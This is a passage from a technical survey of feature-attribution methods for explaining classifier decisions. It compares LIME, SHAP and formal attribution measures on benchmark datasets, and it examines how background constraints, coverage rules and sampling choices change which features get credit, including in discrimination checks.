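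A failed check means that the features with supporting scores were not sufficient for the decision, but neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees that they are. The auditors inferred that claim from the scores. The result is still useful to anyone who reads a SHAP chart as a list of reasons that secured the decision, because this reading was wrong for 27% to 51% of explanations over the whole feature space.

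The heuristic tools were slower than the solver in this experiment, except for SHAP on boosted trees. For a neural network, LIME took 16 seconds per explanation on average, Anchors 11 seconds and SHAP about three minutes, while a solver found an AXp in a fifth of a second. On boosted trees, SHAP took 6 milliseconds, compared with 80 for an AXp, probably because SHAP has a dedicated algorithm for trees. The models were small, though, and solvers slow down much faster than sampling does as models grow.

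### Scores compared with FFA

In their paper on FFA, Yu and colleagues compared the scores themselves on the eleven tabular datasets for which they had exact FFA scores. They replaced negative LIME and SHAP scores with their absolute values, scaled the scores to between 0 and 1, and compared them using three measures.

The error, again the sum of the absolute differences from FFA, depends on the spread of the scores as well as their order. For the original loan, dividing SHAP's absolute scores by the largest one gives about 1, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.05. The FFA scores are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Both methods rank the features in the same order, but the error is 0.81.

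Kendall's tau compares only the order of features in two rankings. It is the number of feature pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten features form 45 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 27 pairs and disagree on 18, tau is 0.2. Unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) can give more weight to the top of the list. At each depth *d*, it takes the share $A_d$ of the top *d* features that the two rankings have in common, and then averages these shares:

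$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The persistence *p*, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall with depth. RBO ranges from 0 to 1, but two complete rankings of the same features always score above 0 because they overlap fully at the last depth. If all depths count equally, two unrelated rankings of six features have an average overlap of 0.58.

| Dataset | Features | Error, LIME / SHAP | Tau, LIME / SHAP | RBO, LIME / SHAP |
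|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 4.48 / 4.47 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.54 / 0.49 |
| appendicitis | 7 | 2.25 / 2.01 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| australian | 14 | 5.13 / 4.49 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.49 / 0.55 |
| cars | 8 | 1.53 / 1.40 | −0.11 / −0.10 | 0.63 / 0.66 |
| compas | 11 | 3.28 / 2.67 | −0.11 / −0.10 | 0.55 / 0.59 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 4.48 / 3.71 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| hungarian | 13 | 4.56 / 4.14 | 0.04 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.49 |
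| lending | 9 | 1.39 / 1.44 | −0.36 / −0.39 | 0.59 / 0.61 |
| liver-disorder | 6 | 2.39 / 2.28 | −0.22 / −0.21 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| pima | 8 | 2.72 / 3.00 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.68 / 0.63 |
| recidivism | 15 | 4.73 / 4.76 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.39 / 0.44 |

No value of tau exceeds 0.27, so neither tool's ranking comes close to FFA's on any dataset. The RBO values look better, but unrelated rankings could produce similar ones. On the lending data, both tools have one of their two smallest errors but their worst tau, so how well they appear to do depends heavily on the measure.

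The results were similar for the two software-defect models. On 500 instances from each project, tau for LIME was 0.05 on OpenStack and −0.08 on Qt, and tau for SHAP was 0.00 and −0.13.

SHAP did better on the shrunken images of digits and X-rays, with a tau between 0.24 and 0.48. On one of the digit tasks, its ranking was almost as close to the exact ranking as the FFA estimate was after ten seconds. LIME's tau was negative on all three image tasks.

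Part of the low agreement comes from ties. The average number of AXps per instance was as low as 1.4 on one of the tabular datasets. If an instance has only one AXp, every feature in that AXp has an FFA of 1 and all the others have 0, so FFA only sorts the features into two groups. Suppose three of eight features form the only AXp, and SHAP ranks these three at the top without ties. No ranking without ties could match FFA better, but tau is only 0.73, even with the usual correction for ties.

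The negative tau values, which ties don't explain, plausibly come from using absolute LIME and SHAP scores. Tau has the same sign for both methods on all eleven datasets, which suggests a common cause. A feature that counts strongly against the decision gets a large absolute score, but counting against the decision adds nothing to its FFA. For the applicant with debts, tau is −1 with absolute SHAP scores and +1 with signed ones. Repeating the comparison with signed scores would show how much of the disagreement comes from taking absolute values.

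### nuSHAP against SHAP

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues similarly compare SHAP with nuSHAP, their tool for estimating corrected SHAP scores. They gave nuSHAP the same inputs that SHAP had sampled, so any difference comes from how the tools use the sample. They explained 50 instances of each tabular dataset and 20 handwritten digits, and compared the tools' top five features using RBO with a persistence of 0.5.

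At this setting, the first place carries half of the weight. Rankings that agree perfectly on the top five features score 0.97. Rankings that share only their first feature score 0.69, and those with different first features score at most 0.47.

| Model | Average RBO on each dataset |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | adult 0.31–0.37, corral 0.50–0.53 |
| Decision tree | iris 0.84, mux6 0.69–0.70 |
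| Nearest neighbours | connect-4 0.19–0.21, spambase 0.41–0.42, spectf 0.19–0.20 |
| Boosted trees | clean1 0.12–0.17, coil2000 0.05–0.08, dna 0.17–0.43 |
| Convolutional neural network | MNIST 0.00 |

Where the table gives two values, one uses signed SHAP scores and the other absolute scores. The choice makes little difference for most datasets, but for dna the two averages are 0.17 and 0.43.

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. This fits the image data and several of the larger datasets but not the small ones. The iris data have four features, so the highest possible value is 0.94. The average was 0.84, which is possible only if the tools chose the same top feature for at least about four fifths of the instances. Agreement was lowest on datasets with many features. With hundreds of features, two reasonable rankings can easily have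 different top fives, for instance if neighbouring pixels carry the same information.

Estimation error may also contribute to the result for MNIST. Corrected SHAP scores add up to 1, so the average score of the 784 pixels in a standard MNIST image is about 0.0013, which is below nuSHAP's error tolerance of 0.0015 in this experiment. Unless a few pixels score well above the rest, which pixels reach the top five could be random.

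nuSHAP and SHAP had running times of the same order on most of the larger datasets. On MNIST, nuSHAP took 49 seconds per instance and SHAP took 281. On the smallest datasets, SHAP finished almost instantly, while nuSHAP needed 1.5 seconds.

### Whether distance from FFA is an error

These comparisons show that the methods disagree but not which one is wrong, because the error, Kendall's tau and RBO are all symmetric. The error is a distance, so someone who regarded SHAP as the correct measure could use the same table to report that FFA has an error of 4.47 on the adult data.

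In their conclusion, Yu and colleagues make their case for FFA conditional on agreement that it "is a correct measure of feature attribution". Elsewhere in the paper they drop this condition and call the LIME and SHAP scores "quite erroneous". Létoffé and colleagues present the results of the nuSHAP experiment as additional evidence of SHAP's limitations, but this likewise follows only if corrected SHAP scores are the right standard.

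The argument for a formal standard therefore needs other support. Constructed counterexamples in which SHAP gives weight to irrelevant features provide some, although these also assume that relevance is the right test. The way the heuristic tools sample inputs provides more. Biradar and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP depend heavily on the model's output for unrealistic inputs, which can make their explanations misleading.

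FFA without background constraints has a similar weakness, as one of Yu and colleagues' own examples shows. A model trained on the compas data predicts that a young African American man with three prior offences will reoffend. FFA ranks "Asian", which has the value "no" for this man, as the most important feature. LIME's explanation matches this, but SHAP gives the feature very little weight, so SHAP is wrong by the standard of the experiment. But if the data place each person in only one ethnic group, "African American" already implies "not Asian". Without that constraint, the solver had to consider people who are both, and these impossible cases may account for some of the high score of "not Asian". Computing FFA again with the constraint would show whether SHAP's low weight was a mistake.

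## What background constraints do to the meaning of an explanation

Background constraints can change a feature's score even though the model stays the same. In the loan example, the applicant's AXps are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, where *a* is proof of income, *b* is a guarantor and *c* is collateral. Adding the constraint that nobody can have a guarantor without proof of income changes the AXps to {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}, which shifts attribution from proof of income to the guarantor.

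### How a constraint moves credit

The arrows in the table lead from each score without the constraint to the score with it.

| Feature | FFA | Weighted FFA | Corrected SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of income (*a*) | 1 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/4 | 2/3 → 1/6 |
| Guarantor (*b*) | 1/2 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/2 | 1/6 → 2/3 |
| Collateral (*c*) | 1/2 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/4 | 1/6 → 1/6 |
| Credit history (*d*) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

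Proof of income loses half of its FFA because one of the two AXps no longer contains it. A guarantor alone now ensures approval, but the guarantor's FFA stays at 1/2 because FFA does not depend on the length of an AXp. The other two scores do reflect the change. The guarantor now completes a sufficient set in two thirds of all orders, namely those in which it comes before the proof of income, the collateral, or both.

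The model requires proof of income from every applicant. It also has a second condition, which applicants can meet in three ways, one of which is having a guarantor. Without the constraint, the scores describe these requirements. Once the constraint is added, they describe which facts settle the decision for someone who knows the constraint. A guarantor then settles it because any applicant who has one must also have proof of income. The score of 2/3 therefore does not mean that the model gives most weight to guarantors.

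Background constraints can reduce a feature's FFA from 1 to 0. The interview model from Gorji and Rubin accepts a student who took Knowledge Representation (K), Probability (P) and Artificial Intelligence (A) but not Logic (L). The ordinary AXps are {L, P, A} and {K, P}, so Probability has an FFA of 1. Under the university's rules, the AXps are {L, A} and {K}, so Probability has an FFA of 0. The model would reject a student with the same record minus Probability, but no student could have that record because Artificial Intelligence requires Probability.

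No published study seems to have measured how constraints change FFA on real data. The 2023 paper on FFA by Yu and colleagues defines it without constraints, and the definition that Cuartas Granada and colleagues use for automata has none either. Such a study would be feasible, because the search for AXps also works under constraints, and experiments on FFA and experiments with mined rules have both used datasets such as adult and compas. The study could report how often the top feature changes and how often a constraint moves a score to or from zero.

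### Credit for a value that counts against the class

In their paper on constraints, Yu and colleagues use a majority vote to prove that a constrained AXp need not be part of any ordinary one. The model returns 1 if at least two of the features *a*, *b* and *c* are 1. The instance is (1, 1, 0), and the constraint is that *a* and *b* are both 1 whenever *c* is 0. Five inputs are then possible:

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Class |
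|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (the instance) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the constraint, the only AXp is {a, b}, so *a* and *b* have an FFA of 1 and *c* has 0. With the constraint, fixing any one of the three features at its value in the instance rules out the last row, so the AXps are {a}, {b} and {c}, and each feature has an FFA of 1/3. Weighted FFA and the corrected SHAP score give the same result.

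The score of *c* is odd because a 0 is a vote against class 1. In this model, changing *c* from 1 to 0 can lose the majority but never win it. The value 0 receives credit only because, under the constraint, it indicates that the other two votes are in favour. The only CXp is {a, b, c}, so losing the majority requires changing *c* to 1, which is a vote in favour.

### Redundant explanations and coverage

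Cooper and Amgoud argue that constrained AXps are only a partial solution because they exclude impossible inputs but do not account for cases where the constraints make one explanation follow from another. For example, suppose a model gives a positive classification to anyone who is a woman or pregnant. Under the constraint that only women can be pregnant, a pregnant woman has the AXps {woman} and {pregnant}. The second is redundant, since whatever holds for all women also holds for pregnant women.

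Such explanations can dominate a count of AXps. In the 21-feature case of another of their examples, the model uses only the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are 1. If every feature is 1, any ten of those twenty form an AXp, which makes 184,756 AXps, and the last feature alone forms one more. The only feature the model uses therefore has an FFA of 1/184,757, while each of the others has an FFA of almost 1/2. The corrected SHAP score is less sensitive to this redundancy, giving the last feature 10/21 and each of the others about 0.03.

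Cooper and Amgoud's remedy compares explanations by their coverage, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. In the majority vote, {c} covers only the instance, while {a} and {b} each cover the instance and two more inputs. The remedy discards {c} because {a} covers everything that {c} covers and more. Counting only {a} and {b}, *a* and *b* score 1/2 each and *c* scores 0. In the example with 21 features, only the AXp with the last feature remains.

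They define three types of explanation:

- A coverage-based explanation is a sufficient set for the possible inputs, and no other sufficient set covers the same inputs and more.
- A minimal coverage-based explanation is one that contains no smaller coverage-based explanation.
- Preferred coverage-based explanations include only one from each group of minimal ones with the same coverage.

These explanations are harder to find than constrained AXps. To confirm that a set has the widest coverage, an algorithm must show, for every alternative set, that some possible input with its values has a different class or that it does not cover more. This test is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, the class of questions about whether every choice has a suitable response, which are the complements of those in $\Sigma_2^P$. To find one such explanation, the algorithm starts with all features fixed and keeps switching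 to an alternative with wider coverage until there is none. With *n* features, this takes at most *n* of these tests, and removing unnecessary features takes up to 2*n* ordinary solver calls.

Using the new types of explanation for attribution raises two more problems. FFA needs the complete list of explanations, and Cooper and Amgoud call listing all the preferred ones a challenging open problem. Which explanation to keep from a group is also arbitrary. When {1, 2} and {3} imply each other and are the only minimal explanations, feature 3 gets all the credit if {3} is kept and none if {1, 2} is kept.

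Selecting explanations by coverage also leaves the loan scores unchanged. {b} and {a, c} each cover four possible applicants, and neither group contains the other, so both explanations remain. {b} and {a, b} cover exactly the same applicants, but replacing {b} with {a, b} would restore the original FFA scores of 1, 1/2 and 1/2 for a, b and c. The proof of income therefore loses credit only because AXps are as short as possible.

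Gorji and Rubin decided against requiring the widest coverage because that requirement can eliminate shorter explanations, such as "in age group 1" in their head-injury example.

### Whether to explain the model or its decisions on real inputs

Researchers who use SHAP disagree over a similar question, which is how to fill in the remaining features when computing the expected output with some features fixed. The observational version averages only over inputs that have the fixed values. The interventional version takes the other features from all inputs, whether or not they fit the fixed values, so it can create impossible inputs. The two versions agree if the features are independent. The original SHAP paper defines the observational version but approximates it with the interventional one.

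The loan example shows the difference if all twelve possible applicants are equally likely. With the guarantor fixed, the observational version considers only the four applicants who have one, and the model approves all four. The interventional version gives all twelve a guarantor, including the four without proof of income, and the model approves eight.

| Feature | Interventional SHAP score | Observational SHAP score |
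|---|---|---|
| Proof of income | 0.299 | 0.149 |
| Guarantor | 0.076 | 0.233 |
| Collateral | 0.076 | 0.066 |
| Credit history | −0.035 | −0.031 |

Observational scores rank the guarantor first, as the constrained corrected scores do. In the majority vote, with the five possible inputs equally likely, the interventional and observational scores of *c* even differ in sign, at −4/15 and 1/15 respectively.

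In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither interventional nor observational scores are right in general. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not from body mass index (BMI). Interventional scores give BMI no credit. Observational scores give it some, because BMI is correlated with features that the model uses, and they give those features less. Crediting BMI is an error if the scores are meant to describe the model, but it is useful if they are meant to show what its predictions are correlated with.

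Each version has a test that supports it. In one, hypothetical loan applicants lowered their predicted risk of default by setting their highest-scoring features to the average. The risk fell much faster when the features were chosen by interventional scores. This result was certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its average. The test also assumes that people can change one feature without affecting any other.

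The other test used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational scores identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because the model used a few genes from each correlated group and observational scores also gave credit to the others. Interventional scores are more useful for finding the relevant genes when the model itself spreads weight across correlated genes.

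Chen and colleagues nonetheless recommend interventional scores for most applications, where the goal is to explain the model itself. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that using these scores separates the model from the context in which it is used, which makes the model's effect on real populations harder to assess. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial and computes both kinds of score for four prediction tasks on US census data.

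Ordinary AXps are interventional, since they describe the model on every combination of values. Constrained AXps are only partly observational, because they exclude impossible inputs but give every possible input full weight, however rare.

### A protected feature with a stand-in

The choice matters when checking a model for discrimination. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if it depends on protected features, and they detect this bias from the decision's sufficient reasons.

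Suppose marital status is a protected feature. For the high-income husband in the earlier census example, marital status is in the only ordinary AXp and has an FFA of 1. With the constraint "husband implies married", its FFA is 0. A program that searches the constrained explanations for marital status would not find it, although the model predicts a high income only for married people. A person would probably recognize "husband" as a stand-in for marital status, but most stand-ins are less obvious.

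Constraints can also reveal that one feature is a proxy for another. Suppose a lender's model approves only applicants who file a joint tax return, and only married people can file one. The model will then refuse every unmarried applicant.

| Explanations | For the refusal | FFA of marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AXps | {tax return} | 0 |
| Constrained AXps | {tax return}, {marital status} | 1/2 |
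| Coverage-based explanations | {tax return} | 0 |

The ordinary AXp correctly shows that the model never uses marital status. Only the constrained list shows that the model refuses every unmarried applicant. The coverage rule removes the marital-status explanation because {tax return} also covers married people who file separately. Cooper and Amgoud call an explanation of this form superfluous, but it is the one someone checking for discrimination most needs to see.

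Computing both ordinary and constrained AXps is therefore worthwhile in such a check, for refusals as well as approvals. When a married couple is approved, marital status appears in neither kind of AXp, because being married does not guarantee approval under this model.

Even together, the two lists miss weaker stand-ins for a sensitive feature. A postcode may predict a person's ethnicity without implying it, in which case no constraint connects the two. Observational SHAP scores can still reveal such a link, and Chen and colleagues suggest using them to detect models that depend indirectly on a sensitive feature the developers left out, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find stand-ins.

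### A mined rule that is false

Suppose the rule about guarantors came from a sample and is false, and someone applies with a guarantor but no proof of income. The explanation {b} implies that this person will get the loan, but the model refuses it. Both ordinary AXps remain true. The original applicant would also be refused if they lost only their proof of income, but the rule hides this risk because {a} is no longer a CXp.

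The majority vote shows a worse case. If only one training row has *c* = 0, and both other features are 1 in that row, a miner will find that *c* = 0 implies *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, with no exceptions. The explanation {c} then means that *c* = 0 guarantees class 1, but the model puts three of the four inputs with *c* = 0 in the whole feature space in class 0. Using coverage removes {c} but not the error, because {a} also fails for the input (1, 0, 0).

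Adding a false rule does more damage than leaving out a true one. Without the true rule, an AXp may contain unnecessary features, but it still holds for every possible input. A false rule removes real counterexamples, so the model can give a different class to a real input that matches the AXp. This can happen even when each mined rule is about 99% accurate, because the counterexamples can be among the exceptions.

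Reliance on a doubtful background rule is harder to notice in an FFA score than in a single AXp. The algorithm that finds the rules behind an AXp works on one AXp at a time, while a score may combine thousands, each with its own rules. Recomputing the scores without the doubtful rule would show how much they depend on it.

### Other ways to discount unrealistic inputs

Checking an explanation only against a sample, as nuSHAP does, doesn't require a solver or a list of rules. With *m* rows and *n* features, finding an AXp takes time proportional to *mn*², and even finding a coverage-based explanation takes only polynomial time.

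An explanation computed from a sample is guaranteed to hold only within that sample. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a model that returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are both 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the AXps are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. In their sample of six rows, feature 2 is 1 whenever feature 1 is, so the AXps become {1} and {3, 4}. Feature 2's FFA falls from 1/2 to 0, and {1} wrongly implies that the input (1, 0, 0, 0), which is outside the sample, belongs to class 1.

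Probabilistic AXps give up certainty instead, since they only have to preserve the class with high probability. Izza and colleagues assume that all points in the feature space are equally likely, so their probabilistic AXps do not discount unrealistic inputs, but with a realistic distribution they would. If the impossible inputs and no others had zero probability, a threshold of 100% would give the constrained AXps.

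A lower threshold can handle rules that are almost true. If 2% of applicants with a guarantor lack proof of income, {b} preserves the approval with a probability of 98%. Under a constraint, {b} is an explanation only if the constraint treats these applicants as impossible. But the 98% is only as reliable as the estimated distribution, and {b} is still wrong for the remaining 2%. The computation can also be much harder. For general logical circuits, even deciding whether a small enough set exists is complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, a class thought to be far harder than NP. However, Izza and colleagues found such sets quickly for decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers.

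Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go further and require that an attribution use no artificial inputs. LIME and the usual sampling version of SHAP fail this requirement, and so would ordinary AXps. Li and Ting argue that most users want to understand a model on the kind of data it was built for, and that its behaviour elsewhere has little practical importance.

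The DFAX method takes a dataset and the model's stored predictions. A feature's score is the density of the instance's value among rows with the same predicted class, minus its density among all other rows. For the twelve possible loan applicants, proportions can replace the densities. All seven approved applicants have proof of income, as does one of the five others, so proof of income scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. The guarantor scores 4/7 − 0 = 0.57 and the collateral 4/7 − 2/5 = 0.17. The guarantor scores higher than the collateral, although the model treats them alike, because everyone with a guarantor also has proof of income.

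DFAX never queries the model, which helps when the model is inaccessible or takes a lot of compute to run. But its scores may not reflect how the model reaches a decision. Two models that make the same predictions on the dataset get the same scores, even if one uses marital status and the other uses the tax return. DFAX also considers each feature separately, so it misses interactions. For example, if a model tests whether the sum of three binary features is odd, and all eight inputs are equally common, each feature value occurs equally often in both classes. Every feature then scores 0, even though changing any one of them always changes the class.
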